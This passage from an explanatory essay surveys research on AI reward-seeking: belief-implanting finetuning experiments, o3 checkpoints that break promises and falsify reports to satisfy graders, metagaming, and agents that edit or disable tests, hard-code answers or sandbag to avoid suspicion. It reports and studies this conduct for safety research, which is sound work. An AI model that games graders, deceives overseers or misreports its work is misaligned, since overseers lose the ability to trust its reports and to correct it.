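Others questioned whether the distinction matters, since the two kinds of agent differ only in rare situations if there is no reward signal to overwrite in deployment. One reply was that a developer who expected a true reward optimizer would work much harder to protect the reward function. Another was that future models may keep learning during deployment, and there would then be a reward signal to overwrite.

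It can also be hard to tell reward tampering from specification gaming. One participant recalled an AI that had to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. That looks like reward tampering, but another participant preferred to see the timer as an input to the reward calculation, like a camera, which makes overwriting it specification gaming. Rewriting the invoicing tests is similar, because the grader reads the expected values.

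### Giving a model new beliefs about its grader

The most careful measurement of what models aim at comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, working with OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a test script in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. The researchers measured reward-seeking by changing the model's belief about what the grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

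They couldn't just state the new beliefs in a prompt, because some were implausible and a model that reads about a grader's preferences may treat the prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a trap and sided with the user.

So they used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages that all take some claim for granted. The model then tends to act as though the claim were true. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described what somebody prefers but never showed an AI acting on that preference, because a model could have copied such an example without caring about the grader.

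Early attempts with a single belief failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. It learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader rewards might infer that users want it too, and comply for the users' sake.

The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and that users prefer the opposite style, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy writes in style $f$, with the grader's preference given first, the measure is

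$$\text{gap} = R(f,\neg f) - R(\neg f, f).$$

The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both the grader and the users, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows the users. The researchers used three choices that hardly affect whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. In other comparisons, they replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should matter little to a coding model, an invented EU law.

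To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership, then tried to identify which was which. This worked every time on short Python problems. But on the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader when the grader and users conflicted. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. The result is still a reason to trust comparisons between related models more than any single gap.

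### Breaking a promise for the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of the reinforcement learning that built o3's capabilities before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about promises, but smaller and less certain on two other evaluations they examined closely.

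A model gives up nothing by choosing one kind of quotation mark over another, so even a slight tendency to favor the grader could decide its choice. The promise task involves a harder trade-off. The agent needs a restricted editing tool to finish its coding work, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if it promises never to use that tool. The agent must either break its promise or fail to finish the work. In this task, the documents describe the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing about whether honesty or finishing the task matters more.

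| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour rules out some of the four targets, at least for this task. An agent that cared only about the task as stated would break the promise in both columns, and one that did what its developers wanted would break it more often in the right-hand column. The late checkpoint instead followed the grader each time, by a margin of 78 percentage points. A test in which the agent has to falsify a compliance report to succeed showed the same pattern.

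This is also close to the test of changing the goal while keeping the options the same. The late checkpoint behaved differently when the belief changed, which a rigid habit of finishing coding tasks regardless of the consequences would not explain. The result doesn't show whether the checkpoint compared the options in its trace or responded to the belief more directly.

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it learned from the documents. It may have already assumed that graders reward finishing, so only the opposite belief gave it a reason to change. The early checkpoint broke the promise less often after either set of documents, perhaps because any text about promises and honesty brings honesty to mind. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

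In one trace, which the researchers picked as an especially clear example, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done. It considers whether the grader would pass an honest report that it can't finish, and concludes that the unit tests would fail. It then plans to make the promise and break it, which it describes as "explicit deception".

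### What training to cheat does to other choices

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had independently trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded any solution passing the unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files. If that was all they had learned, a grader's preferences about Python style should not have affected their behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model shifted toward the grader's preferred way of building lists. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points before the training and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so the result suggests that gpt-oss-120b, at least, has a general tendency to satisfy the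 grader rather than a narrow habit.

### Approval as an end or as a means

None of this shows that a model wants reward for its own sake. Contrastive beliefs can't show why a model seeks approval. It might value approval in itself, which would make it a *terminal* reward-seeker, or it might be an *instrumental* one that pursues approval to protect some other aim, for example by stopping its trainers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish the two.

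The measure also counts cases without reward, such as a model adapting to a monitor in deployment, where no score is used for training. No test gave a model the choice in the third row of the first table, where it could get the reward without the grader's approval.

Training alone may not determine which motive a model ends up with. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) predicts motives from the behaviour that training selects. Two motives that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, as in Turner's example of the red object. Which one develops must depend on other things, such as how often each guides the model's behaviour before training.

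Reading the traces doesn't help much either. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one of the researchers thought the correct interpretation of o3's late checkpoint was "we can't tell what it is", rather than the common view that it was only after reward within the current task and so was less worrying. In honesty tests, any question that touched on reward led the model to speculate at length about what the questioner wanted it to think, and the result could support almost any interpretation.

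### Reasoning about graders before and after safety training

The o3 checkpoints had been reasoning about their graders without any special documents. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked this reasoning through the same training run. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a task presents, as when a tabletop game player uses knowledge their character couldn't have. In one trace, the model considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work, and whether they would catch the method it used to get around the requirements.

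Metagaming became more common on both capability tests and alignment tests during this training. In one alignment test it rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. But in another test, where it could lie to a safety board, its rate of misaligned actions was roughly the same at the end of training as at the start, so a model can think about a grader without obeying it.

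The toy environment gives the model an instruction about which number to give and a conflicting hint that a different kind of number earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, and sometimes did so even after the researchers told it emphatically that they didn't want this. When they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable, it decoded the hint by reasoning alone and used it. When they said that humans would review every case in which it followed the hint, it sometimes generated arguments that the threat must be a bluff.

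The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint did. Safety training came between the two, so the 87% figure doesn't describe the model that customers used. But that training had uneven effects. OpenAI's version of the metagaming post gives rates on three alignment tests for both the late checkpoint and the released model.

| Test | Traces with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
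|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large drop in the first row occurred because the model learned to act well for good reasons or because it learned not to write about its grader. Written reasoning about the grader is rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent.

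Written reasoning can leave out a lot, though. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.8's internals during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. We can't tell from this whether the model wanted approval or used its representation of the grader to understand the task.

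In a trace, pleasing a grader can also be hard to distinguish from serving the developer. According to a comment under *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, o3 often argued itself into the interpretation that its developers wanted the misaligned action. Such a model might sincerely report that it is trying to do what the user meant, while its idea of what the user meant shifts toward whatever training rewarded. Howe and Carroll's small model did something similar.

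### Learned reflexes and flexible pursuit

In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks why models are mostly pleasant to work with if reward training makes them chase approval. Nostalgebraist reports never having seen GPT-5.6 Sol clearly cheat in routine use, although METR had caught it cheating unusually often.

The essay separates *reward-instilled reflexes* from *flexible reward-pursuit*. A reflex is a habit that earned reward in training and persists where it no longer helps, while flexible pursuit adapts to whatever now brings reward. Nostalgebraist accepts that models can adapt to what they think a grader wants, and cites the work on contrastive beliefs with interest, but thinks the annoying behaviors seen in everyday use are mostly reflexes.

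Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large tasks or ones that are hard to check automatically. This looks like a wish to please a grader. But nostalgebraist observes that Claude Opus will readily agree that a particular user dislikes such overselling and then keep doing it, which an agent seeking that user's approval would not do.

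That is good evidence against the user's approval as the target. It is weaker evidence against approval in general, since a model might be trying to please an imagined grader from its training, whose preferences the user can't change. Contrastive documents could test whether the model is doing this or overselling by reflex. If it oversold less once it believed that graders punish overselling, the behavior would not be just a reflex.

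One of the metagaming post's authors disputed the essay's account of everyday use, saying that models regularly cheat on ordinary coding work. Another reader thought the length of a run mattered more than whether it looked graded. This reader had asked a coding agent to keep working until a few hundred tests passed and came back hours later to a report of success, but the agent had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded the answers to ten others. A third reader suggested that models seek the grader's approval when they can guess its criteria, and are otherwise reasonably helpful because that is the easiest way to score well. If so, a developer who announces exactly how the invoicing work will be checked makes cheating more attractive.

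Longer incidents look less like reflexes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an investigation in August, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Whether any of this meets Turner's criterion

Turner's first condition requires a system to take reward and leave the task undone, across varied tasks. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs, which is above Turner's 70% threshold, but breaking the promise finished the task, so the result doesn't test this condition. The choice of quotation marks doesn't test it either. The toy environment comes closest, because a model that follows the hint gives up the instructed answer for the rewarded one, but it is a single artificial setting.

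His second condition is easier to meet. Standard reinforcement learning produced the o3 checkpoints, and the documents described what graders reward without telling the model to pursue it. Both checkpoints learned from the same documents, but only the later one changed its behaviour so much, so it is hard to attribute the change only to the documents making graders unusually prominent in the model's thinking.

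The evidence doesn't establish the third condition. A model that follows a grader's taste in code or breaks a promise to a supervisor isn't tampering with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues describe one incident that comes closer, in which a Claude Mythos model got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was trying to deceive whoever assigns the score, but one incident can't establish a preference that holds 70% of the time. Højmark and colleagues also cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as a sign that a reward-seeker might one day try to seize the reward process, while Turner cites it to show how rarely that happened.

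Turner's prediction has therefore not been refuted, but it is narrow. A model could seek its grader's approval in every task without proving him wrong. The developer with the invoicing program would still have a problem, because such a model would rewrite the expected values whenever it thought the grader would accept them.
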